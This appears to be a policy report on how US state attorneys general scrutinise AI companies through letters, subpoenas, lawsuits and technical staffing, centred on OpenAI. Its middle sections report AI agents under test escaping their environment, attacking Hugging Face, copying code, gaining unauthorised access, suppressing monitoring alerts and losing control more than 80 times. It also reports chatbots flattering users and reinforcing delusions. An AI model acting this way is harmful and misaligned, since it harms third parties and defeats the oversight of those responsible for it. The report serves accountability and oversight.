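| Character.AI limits teens' time and tightens age checks | Late 2025 | August 2025 | A 2024 wrongful-death suit, an expert report, state investigations |
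| xAI takes its first measures against sexual images | January 2026 | Possibly California's cease-and-desist letter | Public anger, two state investigations |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | August, September and December 2025 | A subpoena, Florida's lawsuit, dozens of private suits, new statutes |

Some of the companies' changes came before the letters, so the letters cannot have caused them. OpenAI had already announced its parental controls when Bonta and Jennings wrote in September, although their meeting with OpenAI's lawyers that week might have influenced the company. xAI took its first measures before the 35 attorneys general wrote to it. Meta told Reuters that it had removed the passages about romantic role-play after the news agency asked about them, which was also before the August letter.

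Meta's new limits on conversations with teens are harder to attribute to the letter. On 15 August, Brazilian authorities gave the company 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas. Three days later, Texas opened investigations of Meta and Character.AI, according to PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*. The letter came a week after that, too close to the other two actions to separate their effects.

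The Raine lawsuit explains OpenAI's first changes better than the August letter does. The family's claims concerned ChatGPT, while the attorneys general had written mainly about Meta. When Bonta praised OpenAI's progress, Bloomberg described the company as having acted in the wake of the lawsuit. OpenAI announced its age-prediction system on 16 September, the day Adam Raine's father testified at a Senate hearing, and began using it the following January. Two California bills on chatbots and minors were also nearing passage in September, according to LexisNexis (2025). If OpenAI expected the law to require age checks, it had a reason to start building them early.

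Character.AI had been under pressure the longest. In April 2025, Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory recommended that minors not use AI companions at all. Later that year the company limited teens to an hour a day, according to UNIAN's *Збанкрутілий ШІ-стартап виставив на торги особисті чати 21 млн користувачів*. Minors remained a large part of its business, at least judging by registered accounts. UA.News' *У США 42 генпрокурори просять виключити чати дітей із продажу платформи* reported that about 2.1 million of the accounts belonged to registered minors when the company tried to sell its chats in November 2026.

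ChatGPT for Teens matches the December letter's demand for conversations suited to a user's age, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the letter contributed. OpenAI launched it eight months after the letter and only two months after a group of states subpoenaed the company. By June 2026, more than 100 state laws also restricted AI in some way, including some that barred young users from chatbots, according to The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI*.

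The August coalition sent the same letter to 13 companies, so comparing their responses gives a rough test of whether letters work well alone. If they do, the recipients that had avoided lawsuits and scandals should have changed too. The best-documented changes came from OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, each of which also faced a lawsuit, an investigation or damaging press reports. The letters probably helped employees who already wanted safeguards argue for them, but there is little evidence that a letter alone changed a product.

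### The demand for outside audits

The eighth of the December demands would have opened the companies to the most scrutiny. Independent auditors would examine their models, and state and federal regulators could review the results. The companies would also give auditors and regulators regular assessments of child safety. Academics and civil-society groups could test models before release and publish their findings without the companies' permission.

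No company is known to have agreed to these audits by the January deadline. Friedman (2025) reported in *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* that OpenAI was reviewing the letter and Microsoft declined to comment. The attorneys general had asked for replies by email to lawyers in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, so some companies may have answered privately, and public silence doesn't prove that they refused.

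The companies had good reasons to avoid the audits. The attorneys general wrote in the same letter that the companies might already be breaking the law, and any audit that regulators could review might become evidence against them. Company lawyers would normally want a subpoena before handing over such material. The attorneys general also did not define who would qualify as an auditor or what standard a model had to meet, and they set no consequence for missing the deadline.

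The known changes were nearly all product safeguards, and there is little public evidence that companies acted on the demands about testing and governance. This may be because a company can design parental controls itself and advertise them to worried families. It has less control over the result of an independent audit, and much of the benefit goes to regulators and the public.

### Are the letters just publicity?

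A letter lets an elected official take credit for confronting a powerful company while committing almost no resources. Illinois and Tennessee announced the August letter under nearly identical headlines, each crediting its own attorney general with leading 44 states. Mondaq's *35 State AGs Don't Grok XAI, Issue Letter Of Concern* reported that few of the states that wrote to xAI in January had announced an investigation, and described the states as using the "power of the pen and press." This law-firm analysis suggested that attorneys general use such letters even where they have no clear path to enforcement.

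The signatures were also a poor guide to which states would sue. Forty-seven states signed the August letter, the December letter or both, while Kansas, Texas and Wisconsin signed neither. By late November 2026, 11 states had sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Nine were among the 47 signers, or about one in five of them, and the other two were Kansas and Texas.

Still, some of the states that signed the letters later sued, though the letters may not have caused the lawsuits. West Virginia, one of four states at the head of the December letter, sued OpenAI ten months later. Florida signed both of the large coalition letters before it sued in June 2026. Oregon and Virginia signed the January letter to xAI and sued Musk's companies in November.

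The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 accuse it of reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. All three accusations closely resemble warnings in the December letter, and OpenAI had ten months to respond to these before the suit. The states can argue that OpenAI knew about the dangers and did too little. OpenAI can point to ChatGPT for Teens and its other new protections as evidence that it took the warnings seriously.

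## Finding out what happens inside the company

No company has publicly accepted the outside audits that attorneys general asked for in December 2025, so attorneys general have had to ask AI companies directly how they test their models. California and Delaware can do this in regular meetings under their October 2025 agreements with OpenAI. An attorney general can also issue an investigative subpoena, and at least five offices sent one to OpenAI in 2026.

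### Meetings, reports and notices

Besides holding these meetings, OpenAI must publish an annual report and give both states advance notice of a few major changes. In the meetings, state lawyers can ask questions without accusing the company of anything, and executives may speak more freely when no lawsuit is pending. The lawyers can also learn enough about the business to know which documents to demand later.

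But the executives do not answer under oath, and OpenAI's duty to provide "timely information" is probably too vague to oblige it to report a failed safety test. The California memorandum gives Attorney General Rob Bonta an explicit right to further information only when he is reviewing a change that requires notice, such as a takeover.

### What a subpoena can compel

An attorney general can usually issue an investigative subpoena without a judge's permission or proof that anyone broke the law. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), California's supreme court required only that the agency have authority to investigate the subject, that its demand not be too indefinite and that the information be reasonably relevant. New York's courts also expect some factual basis for the inquiry. Press reports that a company's AI had broken into another business would easily be enough.

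Section 12588 of California's Government Code also lets the state's attorney general question charities' officers under oath and demand records to check whether the charities are carrying out their purposes. He could use this power to ask the OpenAI Foundation what its Safety and Security Committee knew about a dangerous test, even if the company had not sold anything or deceived anyone.

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, demanded a great deal from OpenAI in August 2026. His lawyers relied on the state's consumer-protection law and made 16 requests in the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026). Among other things, they wanted:

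- the name of every employee involved in the testing that led to the attack on Hugging Face
- a detailed description of the safety measures in place during that testing
- all documents about any other break-in by an OpenAI model
- the names of employees who had raised concerns about the safety of any model testing
- documents from which the state could work out the harm to anyone affected.

OpenAI also had to preserve relevant documents, hand over anything it found later and supply an affidavit of compliance. If it withheld a document as legally privileged, it had to identify the author and recipients, describe the subject and explain its claim. The state can use these details to challenge the claim without seeing the document.

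A company that objects usually starts by negotiating. Marshall's lawyers set no start date when they asked for all materials on any policy for testing models safely. OpenAI could reasonably reply that this would cover years of routine work, and offer a narrower set. It could also ask that trade secrets, or details that would help a hacker, get special protection.

If negotiation fails in New York, a company must ask the attorney general to withdraw or change the subpoena before it can ask a judge to cancel it. In California, a company can decline to comply and wait for the attorney general to petition a superior court. The judge orders the company to explain its refusal, then orders it to comply if the subpoena is proper. The company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the judge.

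Courts sometimes block these demands. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order stopping Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton from enforcing one against Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog. The judges thought he was probably retaliating for the group's critical reporting on Elon Musk's social network, X. An AI company whose agents had attacked another business would struggle to argue retaliation, because the state would have an obvious reason to investigate.

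Partial compliance can be harder for a state to deal with than refusal. A company that sends some documents every few weeks can say it is cooperating, while the state's lawyers struggle to prove that it is holding back something important. The lawyers may not know what exists until an employee tells them. Bonta's office has publicly asked anyone with information about the incidents to come forward. Marshall's request for the names of employees who raised concerns could lead his lawyers to useful witnesses, but it could also expose people who complained in confidence.

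Information a company hands over generally stays secret unless the state uses it in court. California makes it a misdemeanor for officials to disclose private records from such an investigation, with exceptions for court proceedings and some sharing between agencies. Companies have less reason to resist if they trust that protection, but the public may never learn what the office found. The 2025 memorandum has no secrecy clause for the regular meetings and doesn't require Bonta to publish anything he hears in them.

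### The coalition's subpoena of June 2026

In April 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced subpoenas about how OpenAI deals with users who threaten to harm themselves or others, according to GigaLaw's *Florida Attorney General Issues Subpoenas to OpenAI Over Threats*. He was running civil and criminal investigations at the same time, and he sued in June.

A much larger group, which Stan put at 42 attorneys general, served OpenAI with a subpoena on Friday 12 June. New York's attorney general issued it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Impact on Users Facing State AG Scrutiny*. ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* reports that Colorado also helped lead the investigation.

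In the subpoena, the states sought documents on advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, minors and older people, deep learning models, model sycophancy and company policies. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes this list from a Wall Street Journal report.

Several of these subjects relate to whether OpenAI profits from chatbot behavior that it knows can harm people, a question the December letter raised without internal evidence. A chatbot that flatters people may also keep them coming back. Records of OpenAI's engagement experiments could show whether employees noticed a trade-off between keeping users engaged and protecting them, and what managers decided. In a consumer-protection case, the states could then compare those decisions with what OpenAI told the public.

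Tom's Hardware reported that the subpoena appeared to be a way to gather information rather than a formal accusation. It came five days after OpenAI disclosed that it had filed confidentially to go public. A company preparing to go public must tell investors about serious legal risks, which gives it good reason to settle an investigation. But 42 offices would probably need more than five days to agree on a subpoena, so the timing is weak evidence that the states planned it around the filing.

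OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would respond "constructively". No public evidence shows what it has produced, or whether the eight states that sued in October used any of it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and they copied some of the company's private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its agents were responsible, according to the critics at Not For Private Gain, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

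OpenAI had some warning. In May, its employees noticed agents communicating with each other but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, its staff linked suspicious activity to the testing and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The company paused the tests after a server crashed on 4 July, made a repair, and resumed three days later.

If the quarterly meetings were on schedule, OpenAI's executives would have met Bonta's lawyers at least twice before the attack. No public evidence shows whether they met or whether anyone mentioned these warnings. The executives could have told the states that agents under test were getting around their restrictions, even though they did not know about the attack. An office that depends on voluntary briefings will hear only what the company has noticed and considers worth mentioning.

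### The investigations that followed

Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI within two weeks of its disclosure, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). They told it to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the testing until it could show the testing was safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). OpenAI could lawfully ignore most of the letter, but not the demand to preserve records, because courts can punish a company that destroys evidence once it should expect a lawsuit.

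Marshall had signed that letter. He announced his subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026), and at least two more offices followed.

| Date in 2026 | State | What it did | Public result by late November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Florida | Subpoenas about users who threaten harm | Lawsuit in June |
| 12 June | New York, for a coalition | Subpoena about ChatGPT's effects on users | None |
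| By 24 August | Alabama | Subpoena about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents | None |
| 30 September | California | Subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks | Lawsuit on 16 November |
| By 2 November | Delaware | Subpoena after the Hugging Face attack | None |
| November | Arizona | Criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies | None |

Bonta had opened his formal investigation by early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarized a Politico report. That suggests he asked questions informally before issuing a subpoena 71 days after OpenAI's disclosure. He also said in September that he was examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks,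 Safety Failures*.

California Attorney General Bonta served the subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September 2026, judging by the date of his press release, which says he served it "yesterday". Reuters, in CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, and Grande (2026), in *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, both date the announcement to Thursday 1 October. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* dates his statement to Wednesday, which would put service on 29 September. But the release says he announced the September investigation "last month", so his office must have issued the release in October.

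Delaware acted later. Attorney General Kathy Jennings's office had served its own subpoena on OpenAI by 2 November, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). No public evidence shows what she has received. She represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, so she has good reason to ask what its directors knew about the testing and when. California's lawsuit may give her access to more evidence, but she is not a party to it.

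Her other known work on AI since July concerns Character.AI. In October she joined a group of states asking a bankruptcy court to protect users if the company is sold, according to State of Delaware News' *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026). Delaware and several other states had already investigated the company and found possible violations of consumer-protection and privacy law, according to CoastTV's *Attorney General Jennings joins coalition seeking protections in Character.AI bankruptcy case*.

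Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes went further than a civil subpoena. On 18 November she said that she had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies because uncontrolled agents appeared to be getting into banks, according to a Reuters report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Her staff had contacted Arizona banks, but she would not name them or the other companies. A criminal investigation does not necessarily lead to charges.

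### More than 80 losses of control

California sued 47 days after serving its subpoena. The most important new allegation in its complaint is that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Lawyers at the California Department of Justice say that the company otherwise supplied mostly public or redacted material and refused to give details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". No judge has ruled on these allegations.

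Descriptions of the 80 cases differ. In the complaint, Bonta's lawyers wrote that OpenAI had "lost control" of agents, which could mean that an agent broke into another company or that it visited a website it was not supposed to use. His office used more serious-sounding language, calling the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported the cases itself and that nobody has independently confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

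The few public incidents vary in this way. OpenAI's agents reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to California's lawyers, and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. In September OpenAI disclosed that agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Without a list of the incidents, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 80 were as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

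OpenAI says it has been open about the problem. When Bonta served the subpoena, company spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News that OpenAI looked forward to providing information and that it had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organizations and published its findings. After the lawsuit, he told the Associated Press that Bonta appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published.

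He has a point about disclosure. Much of what Bonta knows comes from OpenAI, which reported in October that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. Bonta would have had less to quote from a company that published little. If other labs conclude that openness leads to lawsuits, they may publish less, and attorneys general would then need subpoenas even more.

But publishing a report about one attack does not satisfy a demand for records of all the others. In his reported statements, Pusateri neither denied that OpenAI had withheld details of more than 80 incidents nor explained why. On 16 September, OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing incidents in which it promised to put transparency first even when an event's significance was uncertain. If California's account is accurate, OpenAI's refusal to give a state investigator detailed information about the incidents is hard to reconcile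 with that promise.

OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for the redactions. Records of the incidents could contain legal advice, victims' names or unfixed security flaws. The company may also have been unable to review so many incidents in 47 days. Those reasons would better justify a delay, or confidential handling of particular documents, than a refusal to describe the incidents at all. A table listing each incident's date, severity and general type of target would reveal little that a hacker could use.

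There is no public evidence that Bonta asked a judge to enforce the subpoena before he sued. His lawyers referred to "subpoenas" in the plural, so they may have sent others without announcing them. Suing gave him the right to question witnesses and demand documents under a judge's supervision. OpenAI can now demand documents from his office too, and either side may have to make some of its evidence public.

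### OpenAI's first year under the 2025 terms

OpenAI met the clearest deadline in its agreements with California and Delaware, which gave it until 28 October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. In a review that September, the critics at Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not yet appointed one. It had instead appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers, to both boards. Later that month, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board alone.

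The first annual report was due at about the same time, since the recapitalization closed in late October 2025. There is no public evidence that OpenAI had published it by the time California sued. The memorandum requires a report "at least annually" but gives no date, so OpenAI could argue that it had a little longer. A delay of a few weeks would matter little by itself, but the report is the only public account of its progress that the memorandum requires from OpenAI.

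The evidence about the Safety and Security Committee's work on releases is better. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, its chair, Zico Kolter, testified about the committee's two formal requests for a delay. He added that its requests for more data had held up a model "many other times" and that nobody had pushed back. Those delays suggest that the committee examines models before release. The lack of resistance is harder to interpret, because executives may have respected the committee, or its requests may never have disrupted their plans much.

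The committee's part in the Hugging Face events is mostly unknown. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation of the attack, but no public evidence shows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings or approved the decision to resume testing in July. That decision probably fell within the duty to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Judging whether OpenAI complied would require knowing who made the decision and what they considered.

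The same gap exists for Astra, a model that OpenAI found might have critical hacking capabilities. In August the company paused some training and testing and promised new safeguards. It then restarted its largest training run on 28 August while preparing to release Astra. No public evidence shows whether the committee ordered the pauses, approved the restart or voted on the release. Managers may have made all three decisions and informed the committee afterwards. If the committee did take part, OpenAI could easily answer its critics by publishing the committee's decisions.

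OpenAI's rules for such decisions were also out of date, according to Not For Private Gain. The company last revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had promised to review the policy every year and to update it before any model reached a critical level, but by the time of the critics' review it had classified Astra as critical without updating the policy. The policy also did not mention the committee's power to halt a release, which the attorneys general secured six months after the last revision. Neither attorney general required OpenAI to keep the policy current, so this may not break the agreements, but it left the committee without an agreed standard for judging Astra's safeguards.

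The committee may also lack help. Its members are part-time directors, and the critics found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to support its oversight of the company. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants and run its operations, but it had no chief executive. The 2025 terms entitle it to staff and technology from the company at no charge, and the small committee would need both to investigate more than 80 incidents.

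There is no public evidence that OpenAI has notified either state of a change connected to its planned share offering. An ordinary offering may not require notice, and because the notices are not public, OpenAI could have sent one without outsiders knowing. The critics have asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights and the nonprofit's power over the company's board will survive an offering.

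### How an outsider could tell compliance from breach

Anyone can check who sits on the two boards, but most of the important terms concern decisions made in private. Some of the signs in this table are therefore more useful than others.

| Where to look | Sign of compliance | Sign of a possible breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lists of directors | Kolter or a successor chairs the committee, and he and another director serve only the nonprofit | The committee's chair joins the company's board, or only one director is left who serves the nonprofit alone |
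| Annual report | It appears promptly and covers safety as well as products and grants | It does not appear, or omits progress toward the mission |
| Committee decisions | OpenAI describes what the committee reviewed and any release it halted | The company releases a model that the committee had halted |
| Explanations of safety decisions | Minutes or testimony show directors weighing only the mission | Emails show that revenue or a competitor's launch affected the choice |
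| Share-offering documents | The nonprofit keeps its special shares and the committee keeps its approval right | Either right disappears or becomes weaker without notice to the states |
| Court filings | A judge finds OpenAI's answers to a subpoena adequate | A judge orders it to produce records that it had wrongly withheld |

The share-offering documents could be the most useful of these to the public. A company that files confidentially must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. OpenAI would have to describe its major legal risks and the nonprofit's voting rights, and would probably have to publish its most important contracts. Investors can sue over serious misstatements, which gives OpenAI's lawyers a strong reason to be accurate.

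Some signs would be easy to misread. A year without a halted release could mean that the models were safe, that the company fixed problems before the committee voted, or that the committee approved whatever it saw. More incidents might reflect worse control or better monitoring. OpenAI could help outsiders tell these explanations apart by publishing how many tests it ran, what it counts as a loss of control, and how soon it told the committee about each serious case.

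If the attorneys general said nothing publicly, that would not prove a company was complying either. They can negotiate for months without announcing a problem, and the law limits what they may reveal about an investigation. Bonta's office knew about the 80 losses of control before the public did and disclosed them in a lawsuit.

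## Staff, money and technical expertise in attorney general offices

California Attorney General Rob Bonta would have needed staff who could understand OpenAI's records of the 80 or more times it lost control of its agents, even if the company had handed over complete records. The California Department of Justice's complaint lists eight state lawyers under his name: a senior assistant attorney general, two supervising deputies and five deputies. Complaints don't list engineers, so some may have helped without being named.

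### Which jobs need which skills

Attorney general offices already employ most of the kinds of lawyers they need. The California Department of Justice, which Attorney General Bonta runs, has sections for charitable trusts, consumer protection, corporate fraud and cybercrime, according to a budget agenda from the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). State offices are less likely to have their own engineers and valuation experts.

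| Skill | Work on an AI company | Usual source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charity and corporate law | Reviewing a restructuring or a change in who controls the company | Permanent staff, sometimes with an outside firm |
| Consumer-protection litigation | Comparing what a company told users with what its product did | Permanent staff |
| Investigation | Interviewing employees and establishing who knew what, and when | Permanent staff |
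| Engineering | Reading agents' logs, inspecting test environments and checking the company's evaluations (its tests of what a model can do) | Consultants and expert witnesses |
| Valuation | Pricing a charity's stake or the profit from a violation | Investment banks and economists |

One allegation can require several of these skills. Bonta's lawyers say OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. A litigator can find those assurances, and an investigator can find out who saw the warning signs in June 2026. But it takes an engineer to judge whether the signs were clear enough that a careful developer would have stopped the tests.

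### California's AI budget

California's governor proposed $1.3 billion and 6,093 positions for the department in 2026–27, including $691 million for legal services. Two requests were for enforcing new AI laws:

- eight positions and $2.2 million for SB 53, the state's law on transparency in frontier AI
- four positions and $1.2 million for the AI Transparency Act, which mainly concerns identifying AI-generated content.

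Together they amount to about 0.2 percent of the department's positions and 0.3 percent of its budget. The California State Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* accepted both unchanged. The figures understate the department's work on AI because they leave out existing staff who take on AI cases.

The department gets much more money for work that the state considers urgent. It expected to spend $34 million in 2025–26 on litigation with the federal government, ten times the total of its two AI requests. In May 2026 it asked for 16 temporary antitrust positions, rising to 34 a year later, according to MLex's *Calif. DOJ requests $4.1m for 16 antitrust limited-term positions in 2026-27* (2026).

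An August 2025 estimate in the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) describes the eight SB 53 positions as attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, with extra money for consultants. At that point the bill also required the attorney general to collect and review developers' reports of safety incidents. Lawmakers later gave the job of collecting the reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but the attorney general's department still requested eight positions. Its new staff may therefore have more time for investigations than the estimate assumed.

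A more ambitious bill, SB 69, would have required the department to set up an AI team with its own technical staff. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025) reports that the department expected to need 28 positions and outside consultants, at $7 million a year, and said it could not do the work without new money. CalMatters' bill tracker shows that two other committees approved the bill unanimously before it stalled in the appropriations committee on 29 August 2025.

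Bonta started building a team anyway. In February 2026 he said he was "beefing up" his office's expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Reuters gave no staff numbers, so the program is hard to compare with the 28-person team the department had said it needed.

Encode (2025), an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, argued that a penalty won under the law would more than repay the cost of enforcing it. At the time, the bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million, or about five years of the department's estimated costs. The final law caps them at $1 million per violation, which would pay for about six months. The state also collects penalties at the end of a case, long after it has started paying salaries.

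Attorney general offices do not always keep the penalty money they win. California puts many of its consumer-law penalties into a fund for the attorney general's enforcement work, and the four AI Transparency Act positions depend on that fund. But the state borrowed $280 million from it over two years, and the Senate committee's agenda projected that its balance would fall from $216 million to $1.9 million by 2026–27.

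Venture capital for the AI industry has since helped turn California's multibillion-dollar deficit into a surplus, and half of that investment was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state could probably afford a larger AI team now, although the money would come partly from the success of the companies it oversees.

### New York's AI unit

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, from January 2027. It will also provide technical expertise for other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

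New York's ASSET unit appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted entirely to AI, and Attorney General Letitia James was still looking for attorneys to staff it, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The unit will also need engineers to give other investigators much technical help.

New York has budgeted $10.4 million to implement the RAISE Act, but the money is for computer systems and staff at DIGIT, a new state office, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. That is nearly four times what California's Department of Justice and Office of Emergency Services together requested for SB 53. As first signed, the act also let New York's financial regulator charge fees, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Fees are a steadier source of income than penalties.

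Both states are therefore giving some routine supervision of AI developers to other agencies. Their attorneys general will benefit if those agencies share what they learn, but may have to compete with the agencies for the few specialists.

### How much work is one large incident?

This table shows a rough estimate of the work an office would need to do to review the Hugging Face attack if OpenAI gave it complete records. About 700 agents took part over roughly 60 hours, for at most 42,000 agent-hours of activity (700 × 60). The other figures are assumptions, and a staff month is 140 working hours.

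| Task | Assumption | Hours | Staff months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the agents' logs | Software rules out 95 percent, leaving 2,100 agent-hours; an engineer gets through two of these per working hour | 1,050 | 7.5 |
| Inspect the test environment and its alerts | Two engineers for a month each | 280 | 2.0 |
| Read emails, chats and plans | 30,000 documents at 50 an hour | 600 | 4.3 |
| Question witnesses | 15 witnesses at 40 hours each, including preparation | 600 | 4.3 |
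| Research the law, argue over missing documents and draft a complaint | Three lawyers for a month and a half each | 630 | 4.5 |
| **Total** | | **3,160** | **22.6** |

Engineers would do 9.5 of those months, and lawyers and investigators the other 13.1. California sued 47 days after serving the September subpoena. If the eight lawyers on its complaint had worked on nothing else during that time, they would have put in about 12 staff months, nearly enough to cover the legal and investigative work but none of the engineering.

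They had much less to read in practice, if California is right that OpenAI supplied little. An office as small as theirs can write a complaint from public reports and a company's admissions, but would struggle to examine the full evidence as quickly.

OpenAI also admitted to more than 80 losses of control. If each of 79 others took a tenth as much work as the Hugging Face attack, they would add 79 × 2.26 = 179 staff months, bringing the total to about 201. Eight people would need just over two years to finish, even if they had all the necessary skills. OpenAI would probably have replaced the models involved by then.

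The reading time depends heavily on how much of the logs software can rule out. If it ruled out 90 percent instead of 95, reading the rest would take 15 months instead of 7.5. At 99 percent, it would take six or seven weeks. An AI model could do much of this sorting cheaply, but an engineer would have to check whether it had discarded anything important. Using one of OpenAI's own models would also give people reason to doubt the result.

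The California department's plans for a simpler kind of case suggest that two years is not excessive. To pursue illegal online gambling, the department requested two lawyers, a legal secretary and money for consultants, including software experts. It expected that team to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years.

### Borrowing expertise

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, relied on outside lawyers and bankers for much of the expertise needed to review OpenAI's restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice did not disclose their fees when it announced the result. Outside advisers let a small office negotiate with a company that can afford the best lawyers and bankers, but they may hope to work for that company one day. They also take much of their knowledge with them when they leave, while Delaware's oversight of OpenAI continues.

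California can bill OpenAI's nonprofit for experts, but not for their work on security incidents. If Attorney General Rob Bonta hired engineers to study one, the state would have to pay them.

Contingency-fee lawyers cost less at the start because they take a share of what the state recovers. Texas used private firms in a facial-recognition case against Meta that settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), a lead-paint case, California's supreme court let public agencies use contingency-fee firms in nuisance cases as long as government lawyers stay in control. Bonta could presumably use such a firm for his nuisance claim against OpenAI.

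This arrangement works best when a state wants money, as Oregon does in its $2 billion suit against OpenAI. A rule about how OpenAI isolates its test environments produces no payment for the firm to share. A firm working for a percentage might therefore urge the state to accept weaker safety terms in exchange for a larger settlement. State lawyers can refuse, but may find that hard if the firm employs most of the people who understand the evidence.

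States can also share the work, as the eight that sued OpenAI in October 2026 did. In a joint investigation, one team of engineers could study the records for dozens of offices, which would help small states most. But any mistake the team makes may end up in every state's case. Leadership changes can also disrupt joint work, and 13 new attorneys general will take office in January 2027, according to Legal 500. Some of them campaigned on issues such as AI safety, so the turnover could also increase interest in these cases.

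The National Association of Attorneys General trains state lawyers. A short course could teach them which records to request and which excuses to question, but it could hardly replace an engineer's experience.

Employees of AI companies may be the cheapest source of expertise. New York's attorney general has asked them to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential website, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. An employee who knows where a problem appeared in the logs could save investigators months of reading. But an employee may know only part of what happened or have a grievance against the company, so the state still has to check what they report.

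University and nonprofit researchers can find problems that a state would have missed. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working for a nonprofit, found that some Volkswagen diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in laboratory tests. California's air regulator confirmed the problem with its own tests, and Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had cheated. More than 40 states later shared a settlement of about $600 million over consumer claims, including claims about Volkswagen's advertising.

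That approach would suit ChatGPT, because researchers can open an account and test how the chatbot answers a user who appears to be 13. It works less well for unreleased models. The Volkswagen researchers could get a car without the company's help, but outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them or a court orders it. An evaluator who depends on a company for access may also hesitate to criticize it.

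### The task force with OpenAI and Microsoft

Some attorneys general have turned to AI companies for help. On 13 November 2025, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah announced an AI task force with OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025). California and Delaware had finished negotiating with OpenAI about two weeks earlier.

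The task force is supposed to identify new problems and develop "basic safeguards" for AI developers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025), the Attorney General Alliance, a nonprofit where attorneys general discuss policy and enforcement, is also a partner. Jackson said in the Utah Attorney General's announcement that Congress had not put basic protections in place and that attorneys general could not wait.

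The companies know things about their models that no state office could learn alone. They can explain what a safeguard costs, how users get around it and which tests show whether it works. Their engineers might also keep states from demanding something impossible.

But the companies also have an interest in keeping the safeguards modest. If OpenAI helped write a standard and then met it, its lawyers could tell a judge that the states had considered its conduct reasonable. The companies could also steer the discussion toward problems they had already solved, and state officials who depend on them for technical advice may not notice which problems were left out.

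Utah has criticized OpenAI despite belonging to the task force. Brown signed the letter that 15 attorneys general sent the company after the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General. Jackson did not sign, but he is a Democrat and all the signers were Republicans, so this is weak evidence of the task force's influence. Neither state had sued OpenAI by late November 2026, but most other states hadn't either.

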